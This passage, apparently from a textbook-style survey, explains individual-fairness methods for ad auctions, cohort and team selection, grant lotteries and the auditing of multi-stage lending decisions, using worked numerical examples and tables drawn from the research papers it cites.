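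The drawback is that many low bids together outweigh a high one. If one advertiser bids 1 and a hundred others bid 0.1 each, the high bidder gets the space only one time in eleven, and the expected value of the advertisement shown is 18 per cent of the maximum.

Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020) solve this problem in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*. In the simplest version of their rule, the platform starts by giving every advertisement a chance of 1. It then lowers the chances until they add up to 1, as they must. Each chance falls in proportion to 1 divided by the advertisement's bid, so low bids lose fastest, and a chance that reaches 0 stays there.

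With bids of 4, 2 and 1, the platform reduces the bidders' chances at relative speeds of 1, 2 and 4. The lowest bidder's chance reaches 0 first, when the others are at 0.75 and 0.5. The platform keeps reducing those two until they are at two thirds and one third. The expected value is 3.33, or 83 per cent of the highest bid, compared with 75 per cent under proportional allocation. In the case with a hundred low bidders, the high bidder now gets the space 90 per cent of the time, and the expected value is 91 per cent of the highest bid.

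Other versions divide 1 by the bid raised to a power ℓ, and a higher power favours high bidders more. The guarantee is that if no advertiser's bids on two people differ by more than a factor of λ, their chances of seeing any one advertisement differ by at most

1 − 1/λ^(2ℓ).

When ℓ is 1 and each advertiser's bids on the two people are within 10 per cent of each other, the gap is at most 0.174. Keeping the gap within 0.1 would require bids within about 5 per cent. Chawla and Jagadeesan also prove that when ℓ is 1, the auction achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible value, however many advertisers there are. When there are many advertisers, no auction that meets the same fairness guarantee using only the bids on the person at hand can do appreciably better.

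Chawla and Jagadeesan tested the rule on bids from Yahoo's search advertising in 2002 and 2003, treating search terms as people. When the highest bid won, at least 30 per cent of pairs with similar bids got entirely different results. Under the new rule, in the month they show in detail, 90 per cent of similar pairs had gaps of no more than 0.15. With ℓ at 2.5, the auction still achieved over 98 per cent of the possible value, which is good evidence that the loss of value can be small. However, search terms are not people, and the test compared only terms that attracted mostly the same advertisers, because many advertisers don't bid on everything.

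Limiting the difference for each advertisement separately also lets small differences add up. If Alice's chance of seeing each of ten advertisements for well-paid jobs is 0.04 lower than Bob's, her chance of seeing any of them is 0.4 lower. Proportional allocation prevents this because its guarantee covers every set of advertisements at once. The inverse rule doesn't always prevent it, and Chawla and Jagadeesan offer a modified version that protects sets a trusted authority chooses in advance, with some loss of value.

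Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg (2022), in *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search*, extend the inverse rule to pages with several spaces. The platform stops reducing the advertisers' chances when they add up to the number of spaces. With two spaces and bids of 4, 2 and 1, the chances are 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43. The paper also allows for differences in what people click on. Two people whom advertisers value alike may then see quite different advertisements, but each sees more of what she is relatively more likely to click on. This is reasonable if clicks reflect what people want. But if Alice rarely clicks on advertisements for well-paid jobs because she has learned to expect rejection, the auction will show her fewer of them.

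### When the rivals measure people differently

These guarantees assume that advertisers bid similar amounts for similar people, which is reasonable if they all use the same similarity measure. They don't cover the original problem, where a household-goods advertiser may have good reason to value u seven times as highly as v. With λ = 7 and ℓ = 1, the inverse rule guarantees only that the gap for each advertisement, including the employer's, is at most 0.98.

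Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan show that strict fairness for each task can greatly reduce the number of suitable advertisements shown when advertisers compete for the same person. A platform might have nine kinds of advertisement and nine specialists, each suited to one kind. A tenth person, Jack, is suited to all nine and is at distance 0 from each specialist for that specialist's kind. Jack has space for only one advertisement, so his chances of seeing the nine kinds add up to at most 1. Each specialist must have the same chance as Jack of seeing the kind they share, so the specialists' chances of seeing their own kinds also add up to at most 1. Across the ten people, the platform can expect to show at most two suitable advertisements, when it could have shown ten without the fairness requirement. The specialists see far fewer suitable advertisements, with no benefit to Jack.

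They suggest letting each person choose the categories of advertisements she prefers. The platform then promises to show her advertisements from those categories at least as often as it shows them to anyone else. Within a category, similar people must see a similar mix. If Alice is looking for a job and Bob for a credit card, the platform can show each of them only what they chose, and neither will envy the other. If each person chooses one category, the platform can guarantee itself half the value it would get from an auction in which the highest bid always wins, or a third if people may choose two.

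This protects a new mother who chooses only jobs. But the promise covers her preferred categories as a group, so if she chooses both jobs and household goods, the platform can keep the promise by showing her only household goods. One of the auctions that Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan propose gives the space to the highest bidder within a person's preferred categories. Under that auction, she would see only household goods if household-goods advertisers always outbid employers.

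### Meta's adjustment of bids

Meta has adopted a repair for groups, though not for individuals. In 2022 it settled a case with the US Justice Department about discrimination in housing advertisements and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which it later applied to job and credit advertisements too. While an advertisement is running, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people seeing it with those of the audience it could have reached, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together.

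The settlement measures the discrepancy with the same formula as the total variation distance. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience's views but the advertisement's views are 40 per cent male and 60 per cent female, the discrepancy is 10 per cent. Meta has to keep the discrepancy by sex below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and the discrepancy by race below 10 per cent for 81 per cent of these advertisements.

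Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advertisements with and without it. The system reduced the discrepancy but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Another method they tried, based on splitting the budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The extra expense therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

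They also criticise the settlement for counting views rather than people. An advertisement that 600 men see once and 300 women see twice has equal views from men and women, but it has reached half as many women. Race is also difficult to balance because Meta has to estimate it from people's surnames and zip codes. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to correct skewed delivery when such demographic data are missing. Even a perfect balance between men and women would not rule out the earlier case, in which an employer reached half of all women but only 6 per cent of the new mothers.

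## When places are limited or decisions come in stages

It is more common for people to compete for places than for advertisers to compete for one person's attention. Cohort selection means choosing exactly n people from a larger set. It is individually fair if any two people's chances of getting a place differ by at most D.

When exactly n applicants must be selected, their chances have to add up to n, so nobody's chance can rise unless someone else's falls. Deciding each applicant by a separate draw doesn't reliably select n people. If a college has 100 places and gives each of 200 applicants a separate chance of 0.5, it admits exactly 100 only about 6 per cent of the time.

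The college could instead go through the applications as they arrive and stop when it is full, but then an applicant's chance depends heavily on the order. Suppose ten equally able applicants compete for two places, and the college tosses a coin for each in turn. Once there are only as many applicants left as places, it takes them all. The first applicant has a chance of 0.5 and the last has a chance of about 0.02, although D between them is 0 and every toss was fair. Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends or relatives at a company tend to hear about its vacancies first, so the order of arrival is rarely neutral.

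### Shuffling the applicants

Dwork and Ilvento's solution, PermuteThenClassify, starts from a fair rule that gives each applicant a chance as if places were unlimited. It then works as follows:

1. Put all the applicants in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Go down the list and accept each applicant with the chance that the rule gives them.
3. Stop once n people have places.
4. If the number of applicants left ever equals the number of places left, accept all of them.

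Suppose only u and v apply for one place, and their chances under the rule are 0.5 and 0.1. If u comes first, u gets the place half the time and v gets it otherwise. If v comes first, v gets it a tenth of the time and u gets it otherwise. If both orders are equally likely, u's overall chance is 0.7 and v's is 0.3. Both chances have risen because the college must fill the place, but the gap is still 0.4.

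The gap never grows, however many applicants there are. Swapping u and v in any order of the list gives another order that is equally likely, so we can compare u's chance in one order with v's chance in the other, where both stand at the same position. If that is the earlier of the two positions, the same people are ahead in both orders. The college is then equally likely to reach u or v, and their chances differ by at most the original gap.

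At the later position, the other person has already had a turn and may have taken a place. Suppose one place was left when the earlier person's turn came, and nobody in between takes it. Then u gets it from the later position with probability p_u(1 − p_v), and v gets it with probability p_v(1 − p_u). The difference is p_u − p_v, the same as the original gap. Dwork and Ilvento check the remaining cases in the same way and average over all orders.

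Their other method, WeightedSampling, gives every possible group of n people a weight equal to the sum of its members' chances, then draws one group with probability proportional to its weight. This is fair as long as all the applicants' chances add up to at least 1. It is hard to use with large pools, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100.

### When applicants come one at a time

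An employer that has to answer each applicant immediately can't shuffle them. If they arrive in random order and it knows how many will come, it can still follow steps 2 to 4. If someone may have arranged the order to favour u over v, the employer can instead draw n winning positions at random in advance, such as the third and the eighth applicant. This method is fair but ignores merit completely.

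If the employer also doesn't know how many people will apply, no fair method exists. Suppose it has to fill three jobs. It must hire everyone if only three people apply, and because it can't tell whether a fourth is coming, it must accept each of the first three on arrival. Those three are then certain of a job and a fourth applicant has no chance, which breaks the rule unless the fourth is as different from each of the others as D allows.

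Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, study a firm that may hire at most one person and knows in advance how many candidates there are and how their quality is likely to vary. Suppose there are two candidates, each equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1. The firm's best strategy is to hire the first if her quality is above 0.5 and otherwise hire the second. A candidate who comes second then has an even chance of being hired, whatever her quality. If she came first instead, she would be certain to get the job with a quality of 0.9 and have no chance with a quality of 0.4.

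Arsenis and Kleinberg require a candidate's chance to depend only on her quality, and not on when she arrives or who she is. They prove that a firm can meet this requirement and still expect at least half the value it would get by seeing everyone and picking the best. Even without the requirement, no rule for hiring from candidates who arrive one at a time can guarantee more than half. But if the firm must hire someone, a rule that meets the requirement cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best value. In both papers, then, much of the difficulty comes from having to fill the post. Their requirement is weaker than individual fairness in one respect, because it protects only candidates of equal quality, and someone very slightly better may still have a much better chance.

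### Choosing well without widening gaps

A college can always satisfy the rule by drawing names at random. Papers from 2020 and 2021 therefore studied how good a cohort it can select while staying fair. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (Bairaktari, Nguyen and Ullman, 2021) measures a cohort's value by adding up its members' scores. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) merges that paper with the one from 2020, which used a different measure of value.

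They assume that a fair rule has already given each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which could serve as a chance of acceptance. The college only has to make sure that no two applicants' chances differ by more than their scores do, so it doesn't need to know D.

If the scores add up to less than the number of places, the college adds the same amount to everyone's score and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If they add up to more, it subtracts the same amount from everyone's score and raises any result below 0 to 0. For example, if four people with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 apply for two places, the scores add up to 1.9, so the college adds 0.025 to each. The gap between any two people's scores stays the same or shrinks, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no other method gives a higher expected total score without widening any of the original gaps.

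The college still has to turn these chances into exactly two acceptances. It takes two people at a time, say those with chances of 0.125 and 0.325, and gives one of them the combined 0.45 and the other 0. A random draw weighted by their chances decides who gets the 0.45, so each person's overall chance stays the same. If two chances add up to more than 1, one person gets a place and the other keeps the remainder. The college repeats this until everyone's chance is either 1 or 0.

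Bairaktari and colleagues compare the methods on three people with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 who apply for two places. The last row of the table adds the hat.

| Method | Chances of a place | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all scores equally | 0.500, 0.500, 1.000 | 1.500 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.542, 0.542, 0.917 | 1.458 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.625, 0.625, 0.750 | 1.375 |
| Names from a hat | 0.667, 0.667, 0.667 | 1.333 |

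Dwork and Ilvento had expected WeightedSampling to choose better people than PermuteThenClassify, because if the original rule accepts too few people, PermuteThenClassify fills the remaining places arbitrarily at the end of the list. In this example, however, PermuteThenClassify chooses better people than WeightedSampling.

A better pool of applicants can also lead to a worse result. If the weakest of the four people in the earlier example improves from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected total score falls from 1.3175 to 1.2975. The college must now give that person a much better chance, which it can only do by lowering the chances of stronger applicants.

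Sometimes the scores don't capture what the college will end up caring about. For this case, the 2020 paper's measure of value is the smallest ratio of anyone's chance to their score, and the college makes that ratio as large as possible. When the scores add up to more than the number of places, the college scales them all down by the same factor. With scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 for one place, scaling gives chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while shifting all the scores down by the same amount gives 0.467, 0.467 and 0.067. Scaling gives the weakest applicant a better chance than shifting does, but the expected total score is about 7 per cent lower.

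Bairaktari and colleagues also showed how to avoid the impossibility when applicants come one at a time. The employer may reject some people immediately but keeps others on hold until the end. With the measure from 2020, it can do as well as if it had seen everyone at once, and the number on hold grows only in proportion to the number of places. With total scores, it sorts people into narrow bands of width ε, treats everyone in a band alike and keeps a random selection of them. Gaps then exceed the limit by at most ε, and the employer holds no more than about 2n + 1/ε people. For ten jobs and an ε of 0.01, that is 120 people. The guarantee on quality is weaker, since in this example the total score could in theory fall short of the best by up to 2.1, out of a maximum of 10.

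### Lotteries for research grants

Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, already choose partly by lot. They usually fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots with equal chances among those in between. This brings back the problem with fixed cut-offs at both edges of the middle group, where a small change in score can sharply change a proposal's chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards, in which one extra point from one reviewer raises a proposal's chance from 0 to one third. In real reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, they found that a one-point change could move an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs.

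They recommend the same shifting rule, except that the funder first multiplies all the scores by a number it chooses. A larger number gives strong proposals a greater advantage but makes the chances more sensitive to each review. Their aim is to limit how much chances change when a reviewer changes a score. This differs slightly from individual fairness, which compares two applicants in the same round, and neither property guarantees the other.

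### Reserved places

None of these methods works if the college must also reserve places for people who are no different from the rest under D. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, with numbers we have added, a college has 100 places and must give at least half of them to members of set A, which has 50 people. Set B has 250 people, and each member of A has five counterparts in B at distance 0.

The college has to admit everyone in A, which leaves at most 50 places for the 250 people in B. The average chance in B is therefore at most 0.2, so at least one person in B has a chance of 0.2 or less. That person's counterpart in A is certain of a place, so under any lottery or choice of scores, two people who should have equal chances will have chances at least 0.8 apart.

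The problem remains when the sets differ somewhat. In another example, 100 applicants can pay full fees, 1,000 can't, and the college admits 550. Of those who can't pay, a tenth match the payers exactly, half are within 0.1 of a payer and the rest are within 0.25. The average distance is at most 0.15, so the two sets' average chances of admission may differ by at most 0.15. The college can therefore reserve at most 63 places for people who pay, compared with the 50 they would get on average if it ignored money.

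Dwork and Ilvento suggest running PermuteThenClassify separately within each set, which is fair among the members of a set but not between sets. The theorem also depends on D, and a measure that gives people in A extra credit, like the 15 points for v, could make it fair to give them a higher chance.

### Teams and promotions

In a pipeline, people who get through one stage face another. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study a company that hires a team and later scores its members, for example to decide on promotions or bonuses. They assume that the hiring is fair and that the scoring is fair within each team, so two people on the same team get scores that differ by at most D. But two similar people may end up on different teams, and then the within-team rule doesn't apply to them.

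Suppose a company divides 100 people into ten teams of ten and hires one team at random. Everyone has a 0.1 chance of being hired, so the hiring is fair. The company then promotes everybody if it hired team 7 and nobody otherwise, so promotion within each team is also fair. Yet a member of team 7 is certain to be promoted if hired, while an identical person on team 3 has no chance of promotion even if hired. Because the company can choose the teams freely, it could also keep every member of some minority off team 7.

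Ordinary personnel policies can have similar effects. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan compare two teams whose members have qualifications between 0 and 1, where D is the difference between two people's qualifications. In the table, the company either promotes one person from the team, favouring the best as much as fairness within the team allows, or pays everyone on the team an equal bonus based on the team's average qualification.

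| Team | Qualifications | Chances of promotion | Equal bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.25, 0.05, 0 | 60 each |
| Weaker | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0, 0 | 40 each |

Someone with a qualification of 0.8 is better off on the weaker team if the company promotes one person, and on the stronger team if it pays equal bonuses. A person with a qualification of 0.6 on the weaker team has a better chance of promotion than a person with 0.7 on the stronger team.

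A company that has had trouble keeping minority employees might put its most talented minority recruits on the same team so that they can support each other, and spread other talented recruits across the remaining teams. The minority recruits then compete with each other for promotion and get fewer promotions than equally talented colleagues. If the company instead makes each of them the only star on a weak team, they get smaller bonuses than equally talented colleagues on stronger teams when everyone on a team gets the same bonus. A malicious company can make the same assignments in order to hurt minority recruits, and give the same reasons for them.

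### Judging everyone or only those who got in

Whether a pipeline is fair can depend on whom we count. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan imagine two similar job candidates, Alice and Bob, who have the same chance of being hired but never end up on the same team. Suppose that the distance D between them is 0.05 and that each has a 0.1 chance of being hired. If Alice would then have a 0.8 chance of promotion and Bob a 0.3 chance, their overall chances of being hired and promoted are 0.08 and 0.03. The gap of 0.05 is no larger than D, so the pipeline is fair if we count everyone who applied.

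Suppose the company states the chance of promotion in its offer letters. Alice's is 80 per cent and Bob's is 30, a gap ten times what D permits. The unconditional test covers everyone, while the conditional test covers only those who were hired. In the unconditional test, the low chance of being hired shrinks every later gap, so a more selective company can treat the people it hires more unequally and still pass.

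Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan think the conditional test suits promotions and bonuses that come long after hiring, and that the unconditional test may be enough when one stage quickly follows another, as when a company screens résumés and then interviews. That seems right, because an employee of several years compares herself with colleagues, not with everyone who once applied. But the conditional test doesn't cover people who were never hired, so the company must also hire fairly.

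People with the same average chance can also differ in how early they learn the outcome. Danielle's letter always gives her a 70 per cent chance of promotion. Charlie, who is equally qualified, has a 70 per cent chance of getting a letter that guarantees promotion and a 30 per cent chance of getting one that rules it out. Their average prospects are equal, but Charlie knows as soon as he gets his letter whether he will be promoted, and Danielle doesn't. The total variation distance would detect this difference, but it would also treat a promise of 70 per cent as completely different from a promise of 69 or 71 per cent.

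The paper therefore introduces a "mass-moving distance". It is the smallest number m such that shifting every score by at most m/2 can bring the total variation distance between the two people's scores to at most m/2. The distance between a guaranteed score of 0.70 and an even chance of 0.69 or 0.71 is at most 0.02. For Charlie and Danielle it is 0.6.

### Giving similar people similar teammates

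If a company checks its whole pipeline at once, it has to repeat the check whenever it changes its bonus scheme. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan instead want a hiring method that stays fair under a class of later scoring rules, including rules not yet written. The people who hire need to know only how far those rules may vary.

In one such class, the company may score people by comparison with their teammates, but if v took u's place on a team and everyone else stayed, v's score would have to be within D(u,v) of what u's would have been. Similar people therefore score about equally well with the same teammates, but their scores may still differ widely if they get different teammates. The paper proves that the pipeline is fair if similar people have similar chances of ending up with each possible set of teammates, and that for some classes of scoring rules this condition is also necessary.

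PermuteThenClassify already does this well enough for the unconditional test. The conditional test is harder to pass, and WeightedSampling can fail it badly. Someone with a weight of 0 can join a team only alongside people with positive weights, so her teammates tend to be stronger than those of a slightly better candidate. For the conditional test, the paper offers the Conditioning Mechanism, which chooses a team of k people as follows:

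1. Give each person a weight between 0 and 1, with similar weights for similar people.
2. Make a separate draw for each person, with the weight as the chance of success, and list everyone who succeeds.
3. If the list has at least k people, choose k of them at random, all with equal chances.
4. If the list is too short, discard it and go back to step 2.

Repeating the draws until exactly k people succeed can widen the gaps between people's chances. Suppose u and v have weights of 0.9 and 0.5 and compete for one place. If the company repeats the draws until exactly one of them succeeds, their chances are 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.8. If it stops once at least one succeeds, and picks at random when both do, their chances are about 0.71 and 0.29, a gap of 0.42.

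Because the gap still grows a little, two people's weights may differ by at most D/1.6 for teams of 12 or more, and by at most D/13 for smaller teams. The weights must also add up to at least one and a half times the team size, so that lists are rarely too short. For the larger teams, the company then needs at most 1.6 rounds on average.

The method makes it harder to favour the best people. If the weights add up to exactly one and a half times the cohort size, a list has about one and a half times as many people as there are places, so in a large cohort even someone with a weight of 1 gets in only about two thirds of the time. For cohorts of 180 or more, the gap between two people's chances is provably at least 0.485 times the gap between their weights. The paper proves no minimum for cohorts below 54.

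The general guarantee for the conditional test is also loose. It allows the prospects of two people who got in to differ by up to 24 times D, so it rules nothing out once D is above about 0.04. The factor of 24 covers the worst case. For a team of 12 chosen from a large pool in which nobody has a large weight, the formula in the proof gives about 1.3 times D. A company can tighten the guarantee further by making the weights more equal, but it then chooses less by merit.

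### What the remedy rules out

A company that uses the Conditioning Mechanism can't design its teams, for example by putting minority recruits together for mutual support or making sure that a software team has both engineers and designers. The paper has another method for companies that need a particular mix. This method sorts people into groups of similar quality, fixes how many to take from each group and runs any fair selection within each one. The later scoring may then depend only on how many people of each quality are on the team. The shares the company takes from two groups may differ only by about as much as the groups do, so the limit on reserved places also applies here.

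Under some scoring rules, no fair method of selection leads to a fair outcome. Suppose the company hires two of three identical candidates, a, b and c. It gives both hires a score of 0 if they are a and b, 1 if they are a and c, and 0.5 if they are b and c. The only fair way to hire is to make each pair equally likely, but then a's average score when hired is 0.5, b's is 0.25 and c's is 0.75. The rule about substitutes would forbid these scores, because replacing a with b on a team with c halves the score from 1 to 0.5.

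The guarantee also assumes that the company doesn't change the scoring after it sees the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have received the largest one. And it assumes one similarity measure for both stages, although a good engineer may not be a good manager. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan leave pipelines with different measures for future work.

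Later research on decisions made in stages has taken other directions. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses group fairness, and compares groups' admission rates among candidates whose expected contribution exceeds the cost of admitting them. *From Models to Systems* (2024) covers recommender systems in which one program picks out a few items and another ranks them. It warns that the first program may have been built to predict something quite different from what the second ranks by, which is close to the problem of different measures.

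*Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) addresses a practical problem that would also affect individual fairness. A company has interview results only for the people it interviewed, so it can't tell how similar a rejected applicant would have looked at the next stage. The paper assumes that every candidate has some chance of passing each stage, so that the records include people of every kind. A fixed cut-off violates this assumption, but a lottery that gives everyone at least a small chance satisfies it.

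## Testing a system of several decision-makers

The examples so far have supplied everyone's chances. A regulator looking into real lenders has only their records, or permission to send them test cases. It can proceed as follows:

1. List the decisions that lead to the overall outcome and the rule that combines them, and set the similarity measure for that outcome before seeing any results.
2. Get records that follow each person through all the decisions, or the right to query every decision-maker.
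3. Estimate people's chances at each decision and their chances of the overall outcome.
4. Compute the gap in the overall outcome for each pair of people.
5. Compare that gap with the limit and with the gaps at the separate decisions.
6. Locate the cause by changing how one decision-maker treats the worse-off person and computing the gap again.

### A loan and its insurance

Suppose a borrower needs a loan from at least one of three banks, and then an insurer's approval. Each bank approves u with probability 0.3 and v with probability 0.2, and the insurer approves u with probability 0.95 and v with probability 0.90. The two borrowers are 0.10 apart on the measure for loans and 0.05 apart on the measure for insurance, so each of the four decision-makers is fair. The regulator has set the limit for the overall outcome, an insured loan, at 0.10.

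If the decisions are independent, u's chance of at least one loan is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and v's is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Multiplying by the insurer's chances gives 0.624 for u and 0.439 for v. The gap is 0.185, almost twice the limit. It is well below the sum bound of 0.35, so the regulator could not have determined from the sum bound alone whether the system passes.

To locate the cause, the regulator asks what would happen if some of the decision-makers gave v the same chance as u.

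| Who gives v the same chance as u | v's chance of an insured loan | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.439 | 0.185 |
| The insurer | 0.464 | 0.161 |
| One bank | 0.497 | 0.127 |
| Two banks | 0.547 | 0.077 |
| All three banks | 0.591 | 0.033 |

Most of the gap comes from the banks. The insurer's share depends on the order of the changes. Equal treatment by the insurer reduces the gap by 0.024 if the insurer changes before the banks and by 0.033 if it changes after them.

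The repair depends on how the decisions combine. RandomizeThenClassify is for decision-makers that compete for the same person, PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling are for a fixed number of places, and the Conditioning Mechanism is for teams whose members will later be compared. None of them fits three banks that lend independently. If each bank raised v's chance to about 0.253, the overall gap would fall just below 0.10. To achieve this, the regulator would have to limit each bank to about half the gap that the bank's own measure allows.

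### Why the records must follow each person

The gap of 0.185 assumes that the banks decide independently, which their separate approval rates can't confirm. If all three banks relied on one credit score and always gave the same answer, the chances of an insured loan would be 0.285 for u and 0.18 for v, a gap of 0.105. If they always agreed about v but judged u independently, the gap would be 0.444. Matching the banks' records by person can reveal such links, because linked banks refuse the same people more often than independent banks would.

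Joined records also deal with missing decisions. Many borrowers stop applying once a bank approves them, so the third bank mostly sees people the first two refused, and the insurer sees only people with a loan. Each firm's own records therefore cover a selected group, but with joined records the regulator can see whether each person ended up with an insured loan. The regulator must still compare people who were willing to try the same banks, because differences in how widely they applied would otherwise affect the result.

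### One result per person

Individual fairness limits the difference between two people's chances of an outcome, but a record shows only whether each person got it. If u got an insured loan and v didn't, their chances may have been 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 each.

An auditor who can query the system could submit each person's application many times and count the approvals. With n queries per person, the standard error of the estimated gap is

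√(p_u(1 − p_u)/n + p_v(1 − p_v)/n).

When both chances are near one half, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of queries per person. A standard error of 0.0125 requires 3,200 queries per person, and the estimate will usually be within 0.025 of the true gap. Halving the error requires four times as many queries. Querying each of four decision-makers 3,200 times for each of 1,000 applicants takes 12.8 million queries.

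When the chances of approval are small, the difference version of the rule takes fewer queries to test, but the ratio version does not. If the chances are 0.04 and 0.02, about 370 queries per person give the same standard error for the difference. But the second person can then expect only seven approvals, and if the true ratio is 2, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from about 0.8 to 5. Estimating the ratio to within about 20 per cent takes about 7,300 queries per person.

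Software can answer that many queries, but a loan officer would notice receiving the same application 3,200 times. Repeating a query is also pointless if the software always gives the same answer. The hiring models that Bommasani and colleagues studied compute a score between 0 and 1 and recommend anyone who scores above 0.5. For a given set of game results, the chance of a recommendation is therefore either 0 or 1, and one query shows which. An auditor who compares only scores of 0.49 and 0.51 could miss that the cut-off falls between them.

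Access to scores can still reduce the number of queries needed. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for auditing a system that returns a score for each text. The method chooses which texts to submit so that fewer are needed. It tests for differences between protected groups, so it doesn't use a similarity measure. However, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, for fairness among several groups, an auditor who makes too few queries can be wrong no matter how the queries are chosen.

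The regulator can partly replace repeated queries with queries about similar people. Suppose it collects everyone within 0.02 of u and everyone within 0.02 of v. By the triangle inequality, nobody in the first set is more than D(u,v) + 0.04 from anybody in the second. If the system is fair, the two sets' average chances can't differ by more than that, which is 0.14 in the loan case. If the observed gap were 0.185, the regulator could be confident that the system treats some pair unfairly with 3,200 people in each set, but not with 200. A small gap doesn't prove that the system is fair, because unfair differences within a set may cancel out in the average.

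Testing many pairs can also produce many false positives. A test that wrongly flags a fair pair 5 per cent of the time could flag about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 applicants, even if every pair were treated fairly. Bommasani and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they tested hundreds of positions for racial disparities. Correcting for the number of tests reduced the share of positions that counted as disadvantaging black applicants from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent.

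### A test that needs no repeated queries

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, avoid estimating any one person's chance. Their test searches for a similar person whom the model would judge worse, and averages the result over many people:

1. Choose a similarity measure and a sample of people whose true outcomes are known, for example whether they repaid a loan.
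2. Start from one person's record and change it in small steps that make the model's prediction worse. A penalty for distance under the similarity measure keeps the altered record close to the original.
3. Divide the model's loss (a measure of its error) on the altered record by its loss on the original. A ratio near 1 means that the model treats the two alike.
4. Repeat this for everyone in the sample, and compute the average ratio S and its standard deviation V.
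5. Reject the claim that the model is fair if S − 1.645 × V/√n is above 1.25, where n is the number of people.

If the average ratio is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 2, a sample of 400 people gives a value of 1.44, and the model fails. With 50 people the value is 1.13, which is too low to reject the model.

The threshold of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert this ratio and allow a person's loss to rise by at most a quarter. The analogy is rather loose, since the legal rule concerns selection rates for groups, not errors for individuals. In one of their simulations, a fair model would have given a certain trait no weight, but the test accepted weights of up to about 1.5.

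The test was tried on census records, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The similarity measure ignored differences in the data that predict race or gender. Each model went through ten trials.

| Model | Average test value | Trials in which it failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 3.68 | 10 | 0.817 |
| Race and gender differences removed from the data | 1.66 | 9 | 0.825 |
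| Trained for group fairness | 5.71 | 10 | 0.800 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 1.02 | 0 | 0.765 |

Training for group fairness made the model less fair to individuals than the ordinary network. The last model's success is less surprising given that its training used a similarity measure built the same way as the one in the test.

To run the test, an auditor must see how the model's output changes with small changes to a record. This usually requires access to the model's internal parameters, so Maity and colleagues recommend the test mainly for internal investigators. The test also assumes that the sample is independent of the model and that the loss changes smoothly with the record. An earlier test, in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020), worked only when records could take a finite number of values. With a large enough sample, a model that meets the threshold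 has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing. There is no similar guarantee that an unfair model will fail, because the search may stop before it finds the worst comparison. The test also averages over people, so it can miss serious unfairness to a few.

An auditor with access to the three banks' models and the insurer's could in principle apply the test to the whole system. The formula for the chance of an insured loan is smooth, so the search could run through all four models at once. The auditor would still need to know the right outcome for each borrower, and the formula would be wrong if the decisions were linked.

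### Testing parts by replacing them

*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) tests the sixth step of the procedure on a large working recommender system. The system multiplied three scores, one for how likely a user was to click on an item and two for how satisfied the user would be. The study uses group measures of fairness, so it can't show whether similar individuals got similar chances.

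A small example in the paper shows how two fair scores can produce an unfair ranking when multiplied. Two books by non-white authors have click scores of 0.1 and 0.4 and rating scores of 0.4 and 0.1. Two books by white authors have click scores of 0.2 and 0.3 and rating scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Ranked by either score alone, one non-white author comes first and the other last. But the product is 0.04 for each non-white author and 0.06 for each white author, so the combined ranking places both white authors above both non-white authors.

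For the real system, the researchers took pairs of items from two groups in which a user had clicked on only one item, and measured how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher. The rate was 58.6 per cent when the clicked item came from the first group and 74.1 per cent when it came from the second, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. They then adjusted one component's scores to remove that component's gap, left the other components unchanged and recomputed the ranking. Later they retrained the components to reduce their gaps.

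| Component corrected | Overall gap with adjusted scores | Overall gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | not reported |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| First satisfaction score | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Second satisfaction score | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

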